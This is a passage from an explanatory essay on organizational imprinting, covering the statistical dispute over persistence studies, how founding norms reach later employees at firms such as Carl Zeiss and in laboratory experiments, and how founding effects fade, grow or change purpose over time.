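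### The dispute over deep history

Economists have debated these problems most openly over persistence studies, which trace present differences between places to events long ago. Cioni, Federico and Vasta (2022), in *Persistence studies*, examined 75 of them published in ten leading economics journals since 2001. Many report a t statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) of four or more. About two is normally enough for statistical significance at the 5 percent level, so these results look far too strong to be due to chance.

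The standard test, however, treats each place as a separate piece of evidence, even though neighboring places resemble each other. Anything that was more common in northern Italy in the Middle Ages will correlate with almost anything that is more common there now. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly, 2019) replaced the historical variables in a set of studies with artificial noise in which nearby places had similar values. In most of the studies, the noise predicted modern outcomes about as well as the historical variables did.

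Voth, who had co-written one of these studies, replied that Kelly had tested the simplest version of each result and ignored the controls that the researchers added later. His main example was a study by Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann, who found that education was better in the more Protestant counties of nineteenth-century Prussia. Noise predicted education better than Protestantism did in 56 percent of simulations with the simplest version, but in only 1 percent with the full set of controls. Voth also objected that Kelly had chosen outcomes that made results look fragile, and argued that a standard correction, devised by Timothy Conley in 1999, was good enough.

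Conley then joined Kelly to write a new paper, also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly 2024), which reexamined 30 studies, this time using regressions with full controls. In one simulation, they compared two sets of meaningless values for 250 towns. With no correction for spatial correlation, 38 percent of the t statistics were above 2 and 8 percent were above 4. The variance of an average across these towns was about 20 times what it would have been for unrelated towns, so the 250 towns gave about as much information about the average as 12 unrelated ones. Conley's own correction reduced false positives but still left too many when distant places resembled each other.

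When they reanalyzed the actual studies, they added a flexible surface to account for broad regional patterns and estimated the uncertainty from a few large regions, usually four. Only 2 of the 30 results were still significant at the 5 percent level, and 2 more were significant at the 10 percent level.

The Prussian result was not among them. Its estimated effect shrank by only about a sixth, but the uncertainty grew so much that chance could no longer be ruled out. Protestantism may still well have had the effect that Becker and Woessmann reported. In a study of colonial institutions by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, the estimate fell by more than half, and a good part of the original result seems to reflect broad regional differences. Conley and Kelly stress that an insignificant result does not show that history had no effect.

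They answer Voth's complaint about controls, but not his complaint about outcomes. They again tested his study of medieval pogroms and Nazi-era antisemitism only on the Nazi vote share, although he reports stronger results for its four other outcomes. They acknowledge that other regressions in the same articles may hold up better.

The two sides have since moved closer on method. *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026) provides software to detect and correct an extreme form of spatial correlation that can produce spurious results. The problem also extends beyond historical research. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (2025) found that it could affect 63 of the 131 observational papers that five leading economics journals published in 2023.

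Better statistics will not settle everything. *Persistence and Historical Evidence* criticizes two prominent studies that trace the rise of the Nazi Party to distant roots, partly for misusing historical sources and neglecting the rapidly changing context of the time. Huang (2026), in *The Spatial Confounding Endgame*, proved that for data on a fixed grid, an effect of any size and either sign can fit equally well when researchers do not know how the unexplained variation behaves. Getting further requires stronger assumptions or other kinds of evidence, such as observations over time, instruments or negative controls. A negative control is an outcome that the supposed cause could not have affected. For example, if companies' founding blueprints correlate with local rainfall, location is probably behind their other correlations too.

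### What carries over to organizations

Companies also have neighbors, in that they share cities, industries and investors, and founders who once worked for the same employer bring similar habits. Gupta (2026), in *Recent developments in spatial econometrics*, explains that "space" in this kind of analysis can mean a social network or similarity in income as well as geography. Conley and Kelly likewise note that their method could use economic distances. Choosing the distance is difficult and can change the result, because two companies that share an investor may make very different products.

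If the fraternities in each wave copied each other, they aren't independent cases. Stinchcombe's original observation may then rest on about three cases, one for each wave, rather than dozens. Large samples of companies need the same caution, since thousands of firms may belong to a few dozen industries.

Survivorship is a much bigger problem for organizations than for regions, because regions do not go bankrupt. In other respects organizations are easier to study. New ones appear every year, often under different laws or market conditions, and researchers can observe them repeatedly.

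Publication bias threatens both fields. Someone who compares ten founding features with ten later outcomes has 100 pairs to test, and about five will be significant at the 5 percent level by chance alone. If only those five are published, the evidence for founding effects will look stronger than it is. Voth gives the example of witch hunts, which could plausibly have affected later attitudes to women. He knew of no paper reporting such a link, and suspects this is because the link cannot be shown.

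For each of its seven studies, *Persistence* estimates how many hypotheses researchers would have to have tested for the search to undermine the result. Two would be enough to undermine the link between ancestral use of the plough and women's employment today, while the link between the medieval church and modern individualism would survive a search through hundreds of millions.

Publication bias is harder to measure in research on imprinting. The usual check is whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, as they will if journals reject small studies that find nothing. That requires many studies of the same effect, but imprinting scholars have studied very different features and outcomes. The Stanford researchers did publish some null results, including that changing the blueprint had no clear effect on a firm's chance of going public. Voth's proposed remedy, registering hypotheses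 before running the analysis, would suit studies of new organizations particularly well because the outcomes have not happened yet.

The table ranks the designs, from strongest to weakest, by how well they can show that a founding condition caused a feature that lasted.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A chance event changes founding conditions, and researchers follow every organization until it dies | The effect of those conditions and how long it lasts | Whether the event had other effects, and whether other organizations would respond alike |
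| Laboratory groups with random starting rules | That a starting rule can outlast the original members | Whether it does so over decades, with money and careers at stake |
| Sudden deaths of founders | The effect of the founder's continued presence | The influence of other founding conditions |
| Following all organizations from birth, including those that die | How often founding features really persist | Why founders began as they did, and whether the surroundings still act |
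| People who move between organizations | What individuals carry and what organizations keep | Why people moved, and when the organization acquired its features |
| Survivors compared with documents from their founding | What survivors kept | What happened to the dead, and all causes |
| Survivors compared with founders' recollections | How founders connect past and present | The accuracy of memory, as well as the dead and all causes |
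| Old and young organizations compared on one date | That they differ | Whether age, founding period or survival explains the difference |

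## How do founding norms reach people who joined later?

By a company's twentieth year, most of its staff may never have met a founder, even if they still work as the founders did. Historians can use the archives of a few old organizations to trace a norm from one generation of members to the next, and experimenters have done the same on a small scale with norms they introduced themselves.

### From a founder's choice to rules and jobs

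Founders start from models they already know, as Pierre Perrin did when he combined a royal academy with a commercial theater. His 1669 privilege, published by the Paris Opera, repeats his argument that the Italians had founded academies for performing operas. *The production, promulgation, and politics of opera in France during the Enlightenment* (Brown, 2003) names the Académie Française and the academy of painting as the French models. According to the Paris Opera's history, the king also gave Perrin a twelve-year monopoly on sung performances outside the court and let him collect revenue to cover the machinery, costumes and sets.

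Perrin had little to do with what followed. He was in prison for debt when his first opera opened in 1671, and a year later the composer Jean-Baptiste Lully bought the privilege from him. Having paid for the monopoly, Lully had good reason to defend it. Johnson, in *Backstage at the Revolution*, traces the Opera's survival after 1789 to the combination that Perrin had chosen. Vick (2009), in a review also titled *Backstage at the Revolution*, recounts that the revolutionaries ended the monopoly but granted the Opera special subsidies because they could not imagine Paris without it. Vick finds the history persuasive but wonders whether the revolutionaries also found it easy to turn royal glories into national ones, as they did with the Louvre. If so, the Opera survived partly because it was useful to the new regime.

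The steps after the founder's choice are easier to see at Carl Zeiss, the German maker of optical instruments. *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting* (Markus Becker, 2025) uses the company's archives to follow two norms from 1846, when Carl Zeiss opened his workshop in Jena, to 1990. Zeiss insisted on high precision, and he wanted to design microscopes by calculation instead of trial and error, though nobody yet knew how. The physicist Ernst Abbe joined him in 1866 and had worked out the necessary theory by 1872.

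Over the next seventeen years the workforce grew from fewer than 40 people to more than 350, and Zeiss and Abbe had to divide work that a single craftsman used to do. They separated design from manufacturing, and within design they separated calculation from technical drawing. Abbe did all the calculations and drawings himself at first, then hired specialists for each and grouped them into offices. Later managers added more offices of the same kind. A preference about how to make a microscope was now built into a set of jobs, and the company kept filling those jobs whether or not each new manager shared the preference.

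Abbe also transferred the company to a foundation in 1891, and he wrote 122 paragraphs of statutes for it. The statutes required at least one member of the management board to be a scientific expert, and they limited the company to fields that kept a close link between technology and science. These rules described how Abbe had already worked for about twenty years, so his successors did not have to work out what they meant.

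The first person to hold a job can also shape it for later holders without any written rule. Diane Burton and Christine Beckman (2007) studied this in posts such as head of marketing at young firms from the Stanford project. When the first holder had an unusual background for the post, successors tended to leave sooner. But successors whose experience matched the first holder's stayed longer than those whose experience did not, even if that experience was unusual for the post.

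Suppose a start-up's first head of marketing is an engineer. She will probably take on technical tasks, such as writing product specifications, and her colleagues will come to expect them of whoever has the job. A conventional marketer who succeeds her then finds half the work unfamiliar. Successors who resembled the first holder stayed longer. Troubled firms may both make odd appointments and lose staff, but that would not explain this pattern. It is harder to rule out that the firm's product needed an engineer in the post. If it did, the first holder and the best successors met the same lasting need, and the first holder did not shape the job.

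### Who joins and who leaves

Zeiss hired his first employee, August Löber, in 1847. Löber shared his zeal for precision, and Abbe later called him the direct or indirect teacher of all the company's optical workers. People who lacked that zeal had a harder time. Becker recounts that in about 1885 Zeiss examined some microscope stands a worker had made, had him carry them to the anvil, and smashed them one by one with a hammer. Zeiss told him, "Now we are done with each other!" and the man left the firm.

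In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider based a general theory, the attraction-selection-attrition model, on such sorting. People apply to organizations that seem to suit them, recruiters choose the applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. The staff become more alike even if no individual changes. Schneider argued that the founder's goals start this cycle because they determine what attracts the first recruits.

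A hypothetical example shows how strongly hiring and departures can favor a company's norms. Suppose half of the applicants share the norms, and recruiters are twice as likely to hire them as the others. Each year, 10 percent of employees who share the norms leave, as do 30 percent of those who don't. Hiring doubles the ratio of employees who share the norms to those who don't, and the difference in departure rates triples it. If the company stays the same size, the ratio settles at six to one, so about 86 percent of the staff share the norms.

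If the same company doubles its staff every year, the figure settles at about 70 percent, barely above the 67 percent among new hires. This is because more than half the staff at any time arrived within the past year, and few of the misfits among them have had time to leave.

In both cases, what the first ten employees were like eventually makes no difference to the result. Sorting therefore preserves a founding norm only if each generation of recruiters looks for the same qualities as the last. Recruiters may well do this if they favor applicants who resemble them, and a board does something similar when it picks a chief executive to match the company's culture.

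The evidence for the model is suggestive. In 1998 Schneider and colleagues compared personality tests from about 13,000 managers in 142 American organizations and found that managers of the same organization tended to resemble one another. Sorting would produce this resemblance, but people may also grow alike by working together, and the comparison did not examine the influence of founders. The Stanford project provides a better test because some firms changed their blueprint, and with it the kind of employee who fit. In *Labor Pains* (2001), Baron, Hannan and Burton found that the extra departures after such a change came mostly from the longest-serving employees, and that the turnover hurt the firms' later performance. The old blueprint had presumably suited those employees best.

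### Teaching and vested interests

Even well-chosen hires have to learn what to do. Abbe trained one of his successors, Max Fischer, by questioning him for two hours a day about everything he had done, down to the effect each letter would have on its recipient. After two years Abbe was satisfied and abruptly stopped. According to a company document that Becker cites, Fischer then knew what Abbe would have approved in any new situation.

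Others learned founding norms by watching. Abbe had combined physics research with running the factory and finding new markets, and the next generation of managers defined their own jobs just as broadly. When Allied investigators visited in 1945, forty years after Abbe's death, they still remarked on the leaders' technical strength. Stories may also pass on norms. Bryant (2014), in *Imprinting by Design*, proposes that founding teams build up overlapping memories of their early days, which carry their values and goals forward. He suggests that founders could deliberately shape these memories to make the company easier to change, but he does not test this theory.

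The end of the Second World War tested the norms at Zeiss in an unusual way. In 1945 the US Army took 77 of the most important staff from Jena, which was about to come under Soviet control, to the American zone, where they started a second company. Managers in both companies re-established calculation and drawing offices. Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander, whom Becker cites, found that four decades later the two companies still spread their patents across technical fields in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.93, even though one operated in a market economy and the other under central planning. East Germany had suspended Abbe's statutes in 1948, so their legal force cannot be the whole explanation.

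Another, more ordinary explanation for the similarity is that people who know how to make lenses keep making them. Becker also chose Zeiss as an extreme case, because some of its features had survived so much upheaval. His study is good evidence of how a norm can pass through several generations of staff, but not of how often that happens.

By the 1940s many people also had an interest in keeping the foundation as it was. When the authorities in the Soviet zone first tried to take over the Jena company in 1947, employees petitioned to keep the foundation in its old form. The attempt failed, but the state took over the company the following year. Becker emphasizes employees' sense of obligation toward Abbe's rules. But the statutes had also given workers pensions and paid leave, so workers, like the craft unions in Stinchcombe's account of the building trade, had something to lose.

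### An arbitrary judgment in a dark room

Later workers might have insisted on precision without Zeiss's influence, because it is useful to a maker of microscopes. To isolate the effect of transmission, an experimenter needs a norm that nobody would arrive at independently. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell found one in 1961 using the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a completely dark room seems to move. Nobody can check how far it "moved", so people rely on what others say. The encyclopedia entry *Autokinetic Effect* describes how the psychologist Muzafer Sherif had already used this ambiguity to create a social norm in the laboratory.

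People who judge the light on their own typically estimate that it moves about four inches. Jacobs and Campbell formed small groups made up mostly of confederates, actors who claimed to see it move 15 or 16 inches, and the real participants went along with them. After each round of judgments, they replaced one member with a newcomer until all the confederates had gone, and then continued replacing the participants.

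In *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) report that significant traces of the confederates' exaggerated estimates remained for about four or five generations after the last confederate left, counting each replacement as one generation. Estimates then returned to the level of groups that had never had confederates. If a group of four starts with three confederates, everyone who ever heard a confederate is gone three replacements after the last confederate leaves. The norm therefore outlasted everyone who had met its inventors, but only by a generation or two.

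The group's exaggerated estimate faded because newcomers could see the light for themselves. Each leaned toward the group's estimate but lowered it somewhat based on what they saw. If each generation keeps 70 percent of the exaggeration it inherits, 17 percent is left after five generations, compared with 77 percent if each keeps 95 percent.

Lynne Zucker (1977) made the norm last longer without changing the light or the task. She told some participants only that another person would be taking part. She told others that they were members of an organization. A third group also heard that the more experienced participant held the office of "Light Operator" in it. Each newcomer then became the veteran for the next. Zucker measured whether veterans passed the inflated judgment on to newcomers, whether people stuck to it when they came back a week later, and whether they resisted a new confederate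 who gave different answers. On all three measures, the norm lasted better the more the setting resembled an organization.

Mesoudi and Whiten take this as a sign that people conform more readily within a group they belong to. Zucker explains it differently. In a later review of the field, Zucker (1987) describes institutionalized behavior as rule-like and independent of the particular people involved. A newcomer can easily doubt a stranger's eyesight, but the Light Operator's estimate looks like the way the job is done. Her account fits the third condition better, because a title does not make a group any closer. Participants may also have assumed that a Light Operator knew something about lights, and so deferred to expertise rather than to the office.

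On either reading, a young company that gives people titles and writes job descriptions may preserve habits that would otherwise disappear within a few rounds of hiring, whether Abbe's insistence on calculation or an early manager's dislike of meetings.

### Why slow growth helped

The estimates in the dark room had no consequences. In many organizations, though, people do well only if everyone else does their part, and a single careless colleague can spoil the work of all the rest. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), studied this with a game in which each member of a group secretly picks a whole number from 1 to 7, representing effort on a joint report. Each player's earnings in dollars are

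0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

Each player earns 90 cents if everyone picks 7 and 30 cents if everyone picks 1. But a player who picks 7 loses 30 cents if anyone else picks 1. Nobody gains by picking a lower number when the others pick 7, so the only reason to do so is doubt that the others will pick 7.

That doubt grows with the size of the group. If every other player has a 90 percent chance of picking 7, someone in a pair has a 90 percent chance of seeing everyone else pick it, but someone in a group of twelve has only a 31 percent chance. In the earlier experiments that Weber reviews, the lowest choice in the fifth round was 7 in 86 percent of 37 pairs, but it had fallen to 1 in all seven groups of 14 to 16 people.

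Weber asked whether a large group could do better if it started small. In five control sessions, twelve students played together from the start. In twelve other sessions, two students began and the rest joined on a schedule everyone knew, almost always one at a time. In nine of these, the waiting students sat in the room and saw the lowest choice in each round. In the other three, they waited elsewhere and learned nothing about earlier rounds. The table shows the lowest choice in each group's fourth round with twelve players.

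| How the group reached twelve | Sessions | Lowest choice in each session |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve from the start | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grew from two, newcomers saw the history | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grew from two, newcomers saw no history | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

Three of the nine groups whose newcomers saw the history kept a lowest choice of 7 as they grew to twelve members, though in one of them it fell before the fourth round. No earlier experiment with this game had produced such a large group that coordinated so well. In three other groups, the lowest choice had fallen to 1 by the time they reached twelve members. With so few sessions, the evidence is weaker than it may look in the table. If each session counts as one observation, the advantage over groups that began large is not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

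Weber explains the result with a simple model. A player's next choice is roughly

(1 − *b*) × own last choice + *b* × the group's last minimum + noise,

where *b* lies between 0 and 1 and the noise stands for uncertainty about what others will do. Two people are likely to start with a high minimum, because there are only two choices that could drag it down. As they play, they adjust toward that minimum and the noise shrinks. A newcomer who has seen the history adjusts toward it too. One who has not seen it starts afresh, and because the others know this, they become less certain as well. In each of the three sessions without history, at least six of the ten newcomers chose a number below 7 on their first turn, and the lowest choice was 1 by the time the group had eight members.

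So it matters both that newcomers know the norm and that existing members know they do. A handbook that recruits read alone at home could teach them the norm, but it wouldn't show existing members that they had learned it. An orientation in front of colleagues is closer to what happened in Weber's laboratory.

The model also implies that slower growth is safer, which people seem to underestimate. Weber describes a separate experiment in which four participants acted as managers and decided how fast to add members. All four went too fast at first, and coordination suffered. Two started again more slowly, and their groups reached twelve members with lowest choices of 6 and 7. Growth can also create norms. Members of one group came to expect the minimum to fall by one whenever somebody joined, and in later rounds several lowered their choices in anticipation.

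Zeiss grew from 40 to 350 people over seventeen years, or about 14 percent a year. If nobody left, roughly one employee in eight would have been new at the end of a typical year, and each newcomer would have had about seven longer-serving colleagues to learn from. In a start-up that triples in a year, two-thirds of the staff are new, and many will learn the job from one another. When early joiners leave, newcomers also have fewer colleagues who saw how the organization began.

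Still, Weber's players could not talk to one another. They also could not quit or choose who joined them, which excludes all the sorting in Schneider's model. Laboratory groups may therefore make norms look more fragile than they are in companies. *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* reports an experiment with a similar game in which participants could leave groups or merge them. Small "seed" groups set a norm of maximum effort, doubters eventually followed it, and most of the communities developed large groups with efficient results.

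### Useful norms and useless ones

The experiments only partly support the idea that useful norms last and arbitrary ones fade. Choosing 7 was plainly the best norm for Weber's groups, but several lost it. Choosing 1 was the worst, yet it was very stable because no player could raise the minimum alone. Weber draws no remedy from these experiments for a large group already stuck at 1. If a company's first employees learn to expect little of one another, that expectation can last just as well as a good one.

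Other experiments in which newcomers gradually replaced the original members had more encouraging results. William Baum and colleagues let groups of four choose between two sets of anagrams, one of which paid better in the long run. Mesoudi and Whiten report that the groups settled on the better choice over time because existing members steered newcomers toward it, sometimes with false information about the payoffs. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had successive participants build paper airplanes or spaghetti towers, and the later planes flew further and the later towers were taller. Mesoudi and Whiten caution that none of these studies included people working alone for the same length of time, who might have improved just as much.

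How newcomers are taught also matters. Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher had successive pairs play a game in which both players gained by choosing the same option, but each preferred a different one. Stable conventions formed and lasted for long periods when players received advice from their predecessors, but behavior kept fluctuating when they saw only the record of past choices. The record was enough for some of Weber's groups, probably because everyone there preferred the same outcome and needed only reassurance. Newcomers may need to hear the reason for a founding norm that favors some people over others, such as a rule about who gets promoted.

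How quickly people can see results also affects how closely they copy their predecessors. In a later tower experiment, some builders knew that the experimenters would measure their tower only after five minutes and a stability test, so they could not easily judge whether a new design would work. They copied their predecessors more closely than builders whose towers the experimenters measured at once. Each line of builders facing the delay kept its own style, and their towers hardly improved, while scores in the other group rose steadily. A company learns within weeks whether its sales pitch works, but it may take a decade to learn whether it promotes the right people. Founding habits whose results take that long to see can be quite arbitrary and still have a good chance of reaching employees who never met the founder.

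## When do imprints fade, grow or change?

An imprint outlasts the conditions that produced it, but it need not last forever. In the simplest model, it loses a fixed proportion of its strength each year as it falls toward a floor:

strength after *t* years = *F* + (*S* − *F*) × (1 − *r*)ᵗ

*S* is the imprint's strength at the founding, *r* is the yearly rate of decay, and *F* is the floor, the part that never fades. If nothing holds the imprint in place, the floor is zero, as it was for the exaggerated estimates in Jacobs and Campbell's dark-room experiment. A founding rule that nobody can repeal could keep the floor above zero.

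The half-life is the number of years the part above the floor takes to halve. It equals log 0.5 divided by log (1 − *r*) and does not depend on *S* or *F*. The rates in this table are illustrations, not estimates for real organizations.

| Yearly decay (*r*) | Half-life | Strength left after 20 years, no floor | Strength left after 20 years, floor at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 82% | 89% |
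| 5% | 13.5 years | 36% | 62% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 12% | 47% |

In the early years, it is hard to tell whether an imprint will fade completely or level off at a floor. Suppose one imprint loses 5 percent of its strength each year, and another loses 10 percent of whatever strength it has above a floor of 40 percent. After ten years the first has 60 percent of its original strength and the second has 61 percent. After fifty years they have 8 percent and 40 percent. Researchers could hardly tell the two apart with ten years of data, and few studies of companies run much longer than that.

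The "strength" of an imprint can also mean either how much of a founding feature remains, such as the share of original practices still in use, or how much that feature still affects something else, such as profits. A company can keep all its original practices long after they have stopped affecting its results.

### A firm's birth and its chances of survival

The most detailed estimates of decay concern the second kind of strength. *Founding Conditions and the Survival of New Firms* (Geroski, Mata and Portugal, 2007) uses a yearly government survey of every Portuguese firm with paid employees to track 118,114 start-ups from 1983 to 1993. Only about a third of new firms were still active after nine years. The researchers recorded each firm's number of employees and share of college graduates, as well as the growth of the economy, the rate at which new firms were entering the industry, and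 the industry's concentration, meaning how far a few large firms dominated it.

The researchers measured all five conditions both in the founding year and later. Firms that start small usually stay small for a while, so a study that leaves out current size will attribute harm from being small now to the firm's founding.

Their main model is the one above without a floor. It estimates separately how fast each founding condition loses its effect on the failure rate. The effect of concentration had almost vanished after the first year. The effect of the founding share of graduates halved before the tenth year (a decay of about 8 percent a year), that of economic growth before the fifteenth (about 5 percent), and that of initial size before the twenty-first (about 3.5 percent). The effect of being founded alongside many other new firms did not measurably decay.

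Geroski and colleagues compared a firm with favorable conditions on all five measures to one with unfavorable conditions. Between the eighth and tenth years, differences in founding conditions still changed the yearly failure rate by 5 percentage points, almost as much as the 6 points from differences in current conditions.

The longer half-lives are extrapolations, since the researchers observed no firm for much more than ten years. They also tried a model in which each effect shrinks by the same amount every year instead of the same proportion. The effect of economic growth at founding reaches zero after 11 years in that model, while more than half of it remains in the main model. The data support a founding effect that lasts about a decade, but provide little evidence about the second decade.

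It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the founding conditions themselves. A firm may start large because its founder is rich or confident, and Geroski and colleagues point out that either trait would help the firm endure losses for longer. The finding about economic growth is more convincing because no founder controls the national economy. But recessions change who starts firms. Unemployed people are more likely than employed people to start one, and their firms fail more often, so firms started in a recession may do badly partly because of who founded them.

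The finding about graduates fits the idea of a sensitive period best. Firms with a larger share of graduates at founding had a lower failure rate for years, whereas later changes in that share made almost no difference, even though firms changed it a good deal. The researchers suggest that recruits' knowledge takes time to pass into a firm's routines, some of which date from the first hires. Founders who hire graduates from the start may also be better at business in other ways, which could partly explain the lower failure rate.

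*Strategic choice and new ventures* (Bamford, 1997) studied more than 500 independent American banks that opened between 1985 and 1988. The banks' strategic decisions affected their growth, and here too the first decisions mattered most. Offering a broad range of products mattered more for banks that opened in poor markets or with little capital. Early decisions may matter more because of their timing, or because new banks make their biggest decisions first.

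### What wears an imprint down

In the 1950s and 1960s, the Department of Defense was the largest buyer of American semiconductors, and it paid its suppliers' costs plus a profit. This rewarded research more than keeping costs low. Later, the main buyers were commercial customers, who wanted low prices. The firms founded to serve the military still had a strategy suited to a customer they no longer depended on.

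In *Strategic Change* (1989), Warren Boeker found that the circumstances of a firm's founding shape its first strategy by creating agreement inside the firm about how to compete. Later events affect how closely the firm keeps to that strategy. In Favero and colleagues' summary of the study, persistence depended partly on which department had the most influence and partly on how much of the firm its founding managers still owned. A firm that set out to be first with new products, for instance, would give its research department a large say, and that department would then have reason to defend the strategy.

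Boeker and others have found that poor results make change more likely. Success makes it less likely. Geroski and colleagues cite research by Pino Audia, Edwin Locke and Ken Smith, who found that managers were reluctant to give up a strategy that had worked, even after a radical change in their surroundings. A firm that did well until recently may therefore be the least likely to drop its old strategy. Poor results also make an imprint's decay harder to measure, because a firm in trouble may change its strategy, leaders and staff all at once.

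The fall of communism changed conditions for thousands of firms at once. *The Impact of Socialist Imprinting and Search on Resource Change* (Kriauciunas and Kale, 2006) surveyed 67 Lithuanian firms of widely varying size, all founded in 1986 or earlier. Under central planning, the state had set these firms' output and guaranteed buyers for it, so they had little reason to worry about cost or quality. About ten years after the transition, managers rated how well their firm had adapted in six areas, including wages, marketing and technology.

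The researchers also asked why the firm had made each change. They gave an area of the firm a high score for "socialist market imprinting" if managers gave little weight to quality, productivity and cost. Success was about 0.4 standard deviations lower when the score was one standard deviation higher. The published coefficients imply that this difference was about two-thirds smaller in areas where the firm had signed a contract for help from a company in a traditionally capitalist country. Help from other formerly socialist countries brought no such benefit.

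A second score, for changes that firms made to satisfy laws, unions and employees, had no clear link with success. Kriauciunas and Kale think this is because Lithuania's institutions changed more slowly than its markets, so firms were harmed less by keeping the habits that suited the old institutions.

The study is weaker evidence about founding than it seems. The researchers had no measurements from before 1990, and a manager who ignores cost and quality will probably adapt badly in any country. Most of the firms had also operated under socialism from their founding until 1990, so the habits that held them back may have come from decades of daily practice as much as from their first years. The results suggest that a firm changes more easily if it learns from outsiders who never shared its original environment, but firms that could attract a Western partner may already have been more adaptable.

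Staff who stay can also preserve an imprint. Most employees and managers in Lithuania remained with the same firms well into the 1990s. *Set in Stone* found that early culture faded faster once founders had gone, and the same mechanism may explain this.

### When an imprint grows

In the model, an imprint grows stronger every year if *r* is negative. This could happen because people commit more deeply to a choice because they have already put so much into it, or because they get better at what they first learned to do.

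In 1990, Kathleen Eisenhardt and Claudia Schoonhoven published the best-known evidence that imprints can grow stronger over time. They followed American semiconductor start-ups between 1978 and 1988 and found that the founding team's influence on a firm's growth increased as the firm aged.

A gap in size between two firms can widen while the imprint that causes it stays the same. If both firms begin with sales of $10 million, and one grows by 15 percent a year while the other grows by 20 percent because of its founding team, the gap is $4.8 million after five years and $21.5 million after ten. The team has added the same five percentage points to growth every year, and the imprint would have grown only if that yearly advantage had risen.

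Venture capital firms often invest together, and these joint investments link them in a network. In *Persistently learning*, Ni Sullivan, Tang and Marquis (2014) studied firms that began in "small-world" networks, where a firm's partners tend to work with one another and a short chain of partners connects almost any two firms. These firms were later more inclined toward exploratory learning, which means trying unfamiliar things instead of refining familiar ones.

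The founding effect was stronger in firms that later moved close to the center of the network or came to bridge groups with no other connection. According to Ni Sullivan and colleagues, data on American firms from 1995 to 2003 "largely" support these conclusions. An imprint could therefore strengthen in one firm and fade in another of the same age, depending on what happens to each after its founding. The more exploratory firms may also have sought out these network positions, in which case the imprint partly caused them.

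### Old habits with new uses

The model describes how strong an imprint is, but an imprint can also keep its strength and change its purpose. In 2010, Christopher Marquis and Zhi Huang reported an example from American banking. States once differed in whether they allowed banks to open branches. Banks founded where branching was legal learned to run many distant offices under common procedures. When changes in the law later made it easier to buy banks in other states, the same skill helped them absorb the banks they bought.

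Biologists use the term exaptation when a trait that evolved for one use takes on another. Feathers, for instance, may have kept animals warm long before any of them flew. A researcher who judged a bank's founding skill only by how many branches the bank opened could have concluded that the skill was fading while it was becoming more valuable.

State law applied to every bank in the state, so this evidence depends less than most on individual founders' preferences. The skill is one possible explanation, but size is another, because banks with many branches tend to be large and large banks can more easily afford to buy others.

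De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, observed from inside a social venture (a business with a social purpose) how the use of an imprint changed. The founders left soon after starting the venture, but the remaining members reinforced the original imprint from below. New leaders and the outside world also influenced the venture, producing what the researchers call a "sedimented" imprint. The founders' imprint lasted, but its function and outward form changed. Something similar might happen in a hypothetical charity that began with volunteers visiting lonely people at home, if new managers kept the visits but also used them to find donors.

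This single case shows that a founding imprint can survive the founders' departure in altered form, but not how often that happens.

A habit can also go from useful to harmful without changing. In *Born into chaos*, Motley, Eesley and Koo (2023) studied 1,060 ventures whose founders had answered a survey of university alumni. They measured how unpredictable each venture's surroundings were at its founding and how those surroundings later changed. They also measured the founding team's functional diversity, meaning whether its members came from different lines of work, such as engineering, sales and finance.

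One theory is that people from different fields see a problem differently, argue about it for longer and uncover more doubts. This caution helps in unstable conditions, because a team that commits slowly can still change its plans. The young firm therefore repeats the habit until it becomes routine. If conditions later become calmer, the routine remains, but now it mainly makes the firm slow to seize opportunities.

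The results broadly fit. Among ventures born in unstable conditions, those with diverse teams lasted longer if instability kept rising. If instability fell, they were less likely to achieve a "positive exit", the study's measure of high performance. (An exit lets investors cash in their shares, usually through a sale or a stock market listing.) The first finding concerns survival and the second concerns success, so they are not direct opposites. The cautious routines were largely inferred from theory about how such teams behave.

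If Motley and colleagues are right, an imprint's effect on performance is a poor guide to whether the imprint persists. A change in a firm's surroundings can erase the benefit of a founding habit, so the habit may seem to have faded even though people still work as before.

### Later sensitive periods

Organizations can also be open to outside influence after their founding. When a company lists on the stock market, it acquires new owners, has to publish its accounts and often hires executives who have run listed companies before. In a merger, somebody has to decide which company's habits will prevail. A crisis can discredit the old way of working, and a new chief executive may arrive with a mandate to replace it.

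*Optimizing Human Resource Conditions for 20-Year Initial Public Offering (IPO) Survival* (Welbourne, Welbourne Eleazar and White, 2026) treats going public as such a period. The researchers surveyed executives of companies that listed in 1996 and checked which companies were still independent twenty years later. Companies were most likely to survive if their executives put moderate emphasis on urgency and on valuing employees. Companies with a human resources executive were also more likely to survive, which the researchers attribute to continued support for those values.

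"Survival" here means remaining independent, so a company bought at a high price counts the same as one that closed. The executives may also have held their values for years before the listing, in which case the listing did not create the imprint.

Scholars who accept later sensitive periods picture an organization as a set of layers laid down at different times. The decay model can describe this if each layer has its own starting date. Suppose that a founding imprint begins with a strength of 100, that a listing in year nine adds a second imprint with a strength of 60, and that both fade by 5 percent a year. By year twenty the founding imprint has a strength of 36 and the listing imprint 34, so the listing matters almost as much as the founding.

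This account can explain almost any outcome, because a feature that survives can be called an imprint of the founding and one that replaces it can be called an imprint of some later transition. Over twenty years, a company might go through a listing, two mergers, a crisis and three changes of chief executive. If each opens a sensitive period of two years, up to 14 of the 20 years are sensitive, and a change at a random time would have up to a 70 percent chance of falling in one of them.

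Ten of the 67 firms in the Lithuanian study were founded before Lithuania became part of the Soviet Union in 1940. Kriauciunas and Kale kept them in the sample, arguing that war and nationalization had reimprinted them. That is plausible, and treating these firms separately did not change the main results. But if the ten firms had behaved differently, the same theory could have explained the difference as the survival of their original, capitalist imprint.

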